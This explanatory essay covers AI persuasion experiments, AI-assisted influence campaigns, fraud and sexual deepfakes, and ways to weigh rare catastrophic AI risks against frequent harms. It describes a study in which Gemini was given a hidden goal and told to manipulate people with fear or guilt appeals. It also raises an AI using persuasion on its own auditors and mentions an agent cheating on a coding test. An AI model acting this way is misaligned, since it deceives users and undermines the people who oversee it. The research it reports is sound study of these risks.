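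In the 2026 comparison, members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and professional fundraisers moved them by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. With the tool, these debaters reached 9.7 points, still well short of the AI.

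The AI won because it could write much more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where people can't listen that fast, but the researchers did not test this.

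David Rand, who worked on the 2025 experiments, told Scientific American that the shift in candidate preference was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Fewer people would change their vote than their rating, because someone who moves from 80 to 77 points in favour of Harris will still vote for her, and only people near the middle are likely to switch.

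### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a cause and do nothing about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models talked with British adults about eight real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

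The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Telling a model to argue with facts worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilize its supporters than to persuade its opponents.

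AI also did better than professionals at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or with one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

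Google DeepMind, whose framework has a threshold for manipulation, studied both its model's methods and their results. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to put more of their imaginary money into a risky fund. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, made choices about public policy, finance or health. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information instead.

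In the policy conversations, models told to manipulate people used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of their replies. Models given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive still used them in 8.8 percent. Both groups changed more minds about policy than the cards did, and the extra manipulation made no significant difference. Manipulation did help in some of the finance and health experiments. Developers therefore cannot judge how effective a model will be by counting its manipulative tactics, though they may want to prevent those tactics even when they fail. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so the mostly British and American findings may not hold everywhere.

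### Why persuasive models made more false claims

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight ways for AI models to argue, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the models to give a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims using an AI model with web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of them accurate overall. But the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o, among the most persuasive models, fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when the researchers told it to support its arguments with facts. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. That works out to nine or more inaccurate claims in an average conversation,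 up from about two.

The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Rand told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model under pressure to keep producing claims starts to use doubtful ones.

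AI models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. One training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. But in those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought their partner had made things up, so people's own judgment offered little protection against false claims.

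These results make it harder to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, so a listener might not have had time to question any of them, even if they were all true. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible, but they expected opinions formed with so little thought to fade faster than opinions formed after talking with a human. These opinions did not fade faster, so the AI probably wasn't just overwhelming people.

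### What influence campaigns have achieved

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who employed them. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI placed the campaign in the second-highest category on a scale of how far such operations spread. OpenAI had not disrupted a campaign at that level before, and this one probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

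The Russians' internal reports claimed that operatives impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one event took place. After the story reached Poland, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

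AI contributed little to that success. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. They also asked it for help finding events they could falsely take credit for. Their greatest success came from impersonating officials and exploiting an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, which propagandists could have done fifty years ago.

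The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to real publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which typically drew only single or double digits of views, likes and replies, many from the operation's own accounts. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI concluded that AI made the groups more efficient and fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

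Other recent campaigns have had similarly limited reach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked institute that falsely listed UNICEF as a partner and published an index praising Russia. Most posts promoting it attracted few views. OpenAI found no evidence that either of the two China-linked campaigns described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

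These failures do not contradict the persuasion experiments, because the campaigns mostly used AI to write articles, comments and paperwork. The large effects in the experiments came from people exchanging messages with a model for several minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operators have begun using AI to hold such conversations with voters. As with surveillance, OpenAI's reports leave out anyone who avoids its products or escapes its notice.

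### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

A fraudster needs to persuade far fewer people than a political campaign does. Suppose one target in 2,000 sends money. Ten people who each manage 200 conversations a month would find one victim a month. A chatbot that managed 200,000 conversations a month would find 100, even if it were no more convincing than they were.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia. It used an automated chatbot for part of the work and people typing into ChatGPT for the rest. Because of mixed operations like this, any total for AI-assisted fraud is a rough guess, since victims seldom learn whether a person or a machine wrote to them. In the fundraising experiment, AI raised three times as much extra money as professionals did. The appeal was honest and involved only £1, but the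 same ability could be just as useful to someone with a fake charity.

The figures for sexual deepfakes are better, although they give proportions and not the number of victims. The European Parliament says that up to 95 percent of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornographic images and that 99 percent of deepfake pornography targets women, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, to alter or remove clothing in pictures of real people. One fake image showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into X.

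The European Union responded with a ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent. Companies may not offer such systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against creating this material, and people may not use them to create it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Victims can complain to regulators or go directly to court.

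On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these websites may operate from outside Europe, so the ban may depend heavily on the companies that help people find and pay for them. The European Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

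### Whether scale, repetition or trust would change the picture

Most adults have already heard many arguments about the main candidates in an election, which probably explains why the effect Lin found was much smaller than the effects on policy issues. The researchers also paid their participants, and few people outside an experiment would spend nine or fourteen minutes discussing public policy with a stranger's chatbot.

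*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is. A conversation that persuades one person in 20 and reaches 10,000 people wins over 500, while a poster that persuades one in 1,000 and reaches five million wins over 5,000. More persuasive conversations therefore help a campaign only if it can also get people to take part in them.

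The owner of a popular assistant already has a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 30 million voters in a country used one assistant, and it quietly persuaded one in 200 of them to switch sides, that would change 150,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. A rival's campaign chatbot that was ten times as persuasive but reached only 100,000 voters would change 5,000.

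Access to a very large model matters less. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model that can run on a laptop to choose its most persuasive replies, and it became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. If almost anyone can build a persuasive chatbot, the arguments of competing campaigns may partly cancel out, but not if the company behind the assistant that everyone uses favours one side. Even if it gave every customer equal access, the company could do this by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Anyone worried about the concentration of power has reason to watch this more closely than foreign propaganda.

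The effect of repeated conversations is uncertain. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40 percent of that remains after a month, and each later conversation adds another 10. A second conversation after a month would bring the total to 14, and with monthly conversations it would eventually level off at about 17. But the effect seems to fade more slowly after the first month than this calculation assumes. Losing 60 percent every month would leave almost nothing after ten months, whereas in the 2026 experiments about 14 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months. The total might therefore exceed 17 points, or people might tire of the argument and stop listening. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers and pundits generally accept that the effects of partisan media accumulate with repeated exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues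 say that researchers still need to test whether this happens with AI conversations.

A trusted assistant might also know its user well enough to apply personal pressure. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that AI systems with relationships to their users could persuade them in subtle and obvious ways, and could make political advertising far more effective. So far, personalisation has added little to AI's persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, giving models people's opinions and personal details increased the average shift by only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

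However, all of those conversations were between strangers. An assistant that has helped someone through an illness or a divorce has a kind of influence that a list of nine facts about them cannot reproduce. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that relationships can make messages unusually effective. They also point out that an AI system with its own aims could use its persuasive ability on the people auditing it, a danger that grows as those people rely on it for more of their work.

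Outsiders could look for political bias by asking an assistant the same questions from many new accounts and comparing its answers over time. This would probably reveal an assistant that favoured one party with every user, but it would miss one that pressured only certain people after months of private conversation. Detecting that would require the company's records or users willing to share their conversations.

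## How to weigh rare extreme harms against frequent smaller ones

Fraud, wrongful arrests and deepfakes hurt people every year, whereas an engineered pandemic would probably hurt nobody for years and then kill millions. The usual way to compare such harms is by expected harm:

expected harm = (probability of harm A × size of harm A) + (probability of harm B × size of harm B) + …

Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic would kill 10 million people and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year. Its expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. If everyday abuses of AI, such as blackmail that drives victims to suicide, cause 5,000 deaths a year, the pandemic's expected harm is twice as large. If the pandemic's yearly chance is 0.01 percent, its expected harm falls to 1,000 deaths a year, a fifth of the harm from everyday abuses. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected harm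 rises to 100,000 deaths a year, twenty times the harm from everyday abuses.

All these numbers are invented, but they show that the ranking can depend on a probability nobody can measure well. Serious estimates vary about as much as these do. For example, GovAI's model of an epidemic caused by someone using AI coaching gives a yearly probability of 0.15 to 13 percent.

Someone who thinks estimates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent are equally likely to be correct should use their average, 0.37 percent, which gives 37,000 expected deaths a year. About 90 percent of that total comes from the highest estimate. If the highest estimate had only a 1 in 50 chance of being right, and the other two were equally likely, the total would be about 7,400. Much of the argument is therefore about how likely the highest estimate is to be right.

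### Where the formula strains

When police jail someone for a political post, or classmates pass round a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, the harm is serious but nobody dies. To weigh such harms against a pandemic, someone has to decide how many of them are as bad as one death. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over three rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

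That scale equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 a life, whereas GovAI's model uses roughly $8 million a life. The scale also puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same class as a million deaths, though the researchers concede that such rule might belong with disasters that kill more than 100 million. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate even in broad categories.

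Decision-makers can make clear how they weigh different harms by listing deaths, wrongful detentions and financial losses separately, then stating which trade-offs they accept. Some people would instead treat basic rights as limits. On that view, a government may not jail innocent people however many deaths it expects to prevent, so adding up the harms does not settle whether a policy is acceptable.

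The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, while forecasters in tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of the gap comes from definitions. In one tournament, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed 800 million people, whereas a $100 billion loss counts in the experts' study even if nobody dies.

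The formula is also hard to apply to irreversible losses. Counting only the deaths of people now alive leaves out everyone who would have lived later, but if those future people are included, their number can outweigh everything else. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction would have the same expected harm as the invented pandemic at 0.1 percent.

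### Tiny chances of vast losses

Philosophers often illustrate this problem with *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), in which an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a deal. In exchange for a wallet worth one happy day, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, so he expects to gain 100 days for giving up one. Because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet. Anyone could persuade him in the same way by promising a large enough reward.

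*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing to bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff is harder to justify than it seems. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks sensible. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises an unimaginable number of years but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

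Any theory of how to weigh tiny chances of extreme outcomes has an unattractive implication. Under a "reckless" theory, we would give up a certain good for a minute chance of a vast one, while under a "timid" theory, we would at some point refuse a far larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same holds for harms, so a reckless planner would accept a certain epidemic to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough disaster.

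Some philosophers avoid recklessness by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many. A limit could also make the importance of helping people here depend on how many people live well in distant galaxies.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the answer then depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1 percent risk of an engineered pandemic might consist of 10,000 separate pathways, each with a one-in-a-million chance. A planner whose cut-off was higher than one in a million would ignore every pathway, and therefore the whole risk.

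A more careful version, tail discounting, ignores only the far ends of the range, where the chance of an outcome at least as extreme falls below the cut-off. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes a flaw in this version too, which is that someone who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* still defends the common-sense view that people need not worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value, and argues that some objections to this view also apply to its opponents' views.

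Most of the AI dispute is about larger probabilities than these. Even the sceptical median forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 project gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that extinction would still count under tail discounting, because outcomes better and worse than extinction are both likely enough. People also act on much smaller risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts a point by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, yet nobody calls wearing a seat belt fanatical. The post rejects the analogy, and a seat belt is certainly an easier case, since it costs almost nothing and researchers have measured how well it works.

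The difficulty returns when one person asks what their own contribution achieves. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint of beer by appealing to the tiny effect that everyday actions might have on humanity's future. Real decisions about extinction risk, however, usually make a small change to a middling probability, as a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* points out. A law that lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.99 percent, for example, does not rely on a nearly impossible event.

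If we count trillions of future people, even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of human extinction can outweigh a present harm. The same reduction would save 0.008 expected lives if we count only the 8 billion people now alive. The case for preparing for a pandemic doesn't depend on counting future people.

### How other fields plan for disaster

British government departments compare national emergencies by scoring a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one on likelihood and impact, without reducing them to one expected total. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes this scenario as the worst plausible version of the emergency after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, stresses that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

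Planners give every risk a worst case so that they don't compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). People often make this mistake when they argue about AI, comparing an AI takeover with a single deepfake, or a permanent surveillance state with an agent that cheats on a coding test. It would be fairer to compare the takeover with the surveillance state, and the cheating agent with the deepfake.

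According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, government departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, using data, modelling and expert judgement. For attacks, they look two years ahead and combine the attackers' intent and capability with the target's vulnerability. Most tests of AI uplift concern only capability.

The government's estimates are still broad. It gives a pandemic of any origin a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years, or roughly 1 to 6 percent a year. If the invented pandemic were a natural hazard, its three possible probabilities would fall into three different bands. The government partly gets around this by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, with stockpiles and expert response teams. Hospitals need the same protective equipment whether a virus came from an animal or from someone who made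 it with a chatbot's help. Much of this preparation is therefore worthwhile even if the AI scenario is very unlikely.

The register is less helpful with slow harms. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk and assesses it separately, though departments must show how chronic risks could worsen sudden ones. The seven kinds of impact that the government scores include human welfare, the economy and essential services, but not liberty.

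Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of accidents that have never happened because they have records of how often parts fail. They use fault trees to work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees to follow what might happen after one failure. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail about once in 100,000 years. Floods that disable both pumps would make this far more common, so engineers also have to look for shared causes.

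Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they have divided nine cyberattack scenarios into steps, set a baseline without AI, and combined estimates for the steps into an overall risk. Loss of control is harder to model this way because it has no relevant historical record. AI developers also write their own thresholds for acceptable risk, whereas in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents.

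Safety regulators call for reducing risks that are neither intolerable nor negligible as far as is reasonably practicable. Applying this rule requires a rough idea of the risk and a good idea of what each precaution would achieve.

### What the next unit of effort achieves

Someone with a budget needs to know how much the next million would reduce each harm, which is a separate question from which harm is worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the money could pay for one of three measures. A pandemic measure would cut the pandemic risk by 1 percent. An anti-abuse measure would cut the 5,000 deaths from everyday abuses by 4 percent. A shared measure would cut the pandemic risk by 1 percent and the everyday deaths by 3 percent.

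| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Deaths prevented a year by the pandemic measure | By the anti-abuse measure | By the shared measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 1,150 |

If the yearly chance of the pandemic is 0.1 percent, the pandemic is the worse harm, but the anti-abuse measure saves twice as many lives as the pandemic measure. The two measures save the same number at 0.2 percent, so someone choosing between them only needs to judge whether the true chance is above or below that. The shared measure ranks first in two rows and a fairly close second in the other, so it is a good choice for anyone who can't judge. The percentages would shift as spending grew, because people usually take the cheapest precautions first.

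Few real figures of this kind exist. The 272 experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", which gives a rough idea of what such efforts might achieve.

| Risk | Without new safeguards | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18% | 11% |
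| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The risk from competition falls by more than half, the largest proportional drop in the table, though it does not start as the largest risk. However, the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the study did not cover what any of them would cost.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. The experts gave the main responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models, and rated users and the wider public as the most exposed. A bank can delay a suspicious payment and a developer can stop its model from answering questions about viruses, but neither can do what the other does. It may therefore make sense for the bank to put its next hour of work into preventing fraud and for the developer to put its next hour into preventing weapons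 misuse.

Protecting models from theft can help prevent both rare extreme harms and frequent smaller ones. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. One buyer might use the copy to plan a biological attack, another to defraud pensioners, and a police state to identify its anonymous critics. Better security makes all three harder, so people can support it without agreeing on how likely a pandemic is. It does nothing about a government that uses the model lawfully, and it loses value once anyone can download an equally capable model. Developers may also spend too little on security unless the law requires more, because they pay for it while much of the benefit goes to other people.

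Monitoring users' conversations can reduce one kind of harm while adding to another, as can restricting or spreading access to strong models. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If a monitor flags 90 of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else, it will wrongly flag about 100,000 people. Each of those people loses little if another automated check clears them and the company deletes the records, but if the company passes their names to police who keep a list, the monitoring has become a surveillance programme.

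A short limit on how long companies keep records might prevent much of the abuse of those records while missing only a few attackers. Where screening synthetic DNA orders offers some of the same protection, a government could fund that screening before asking companies to store more of what people type.
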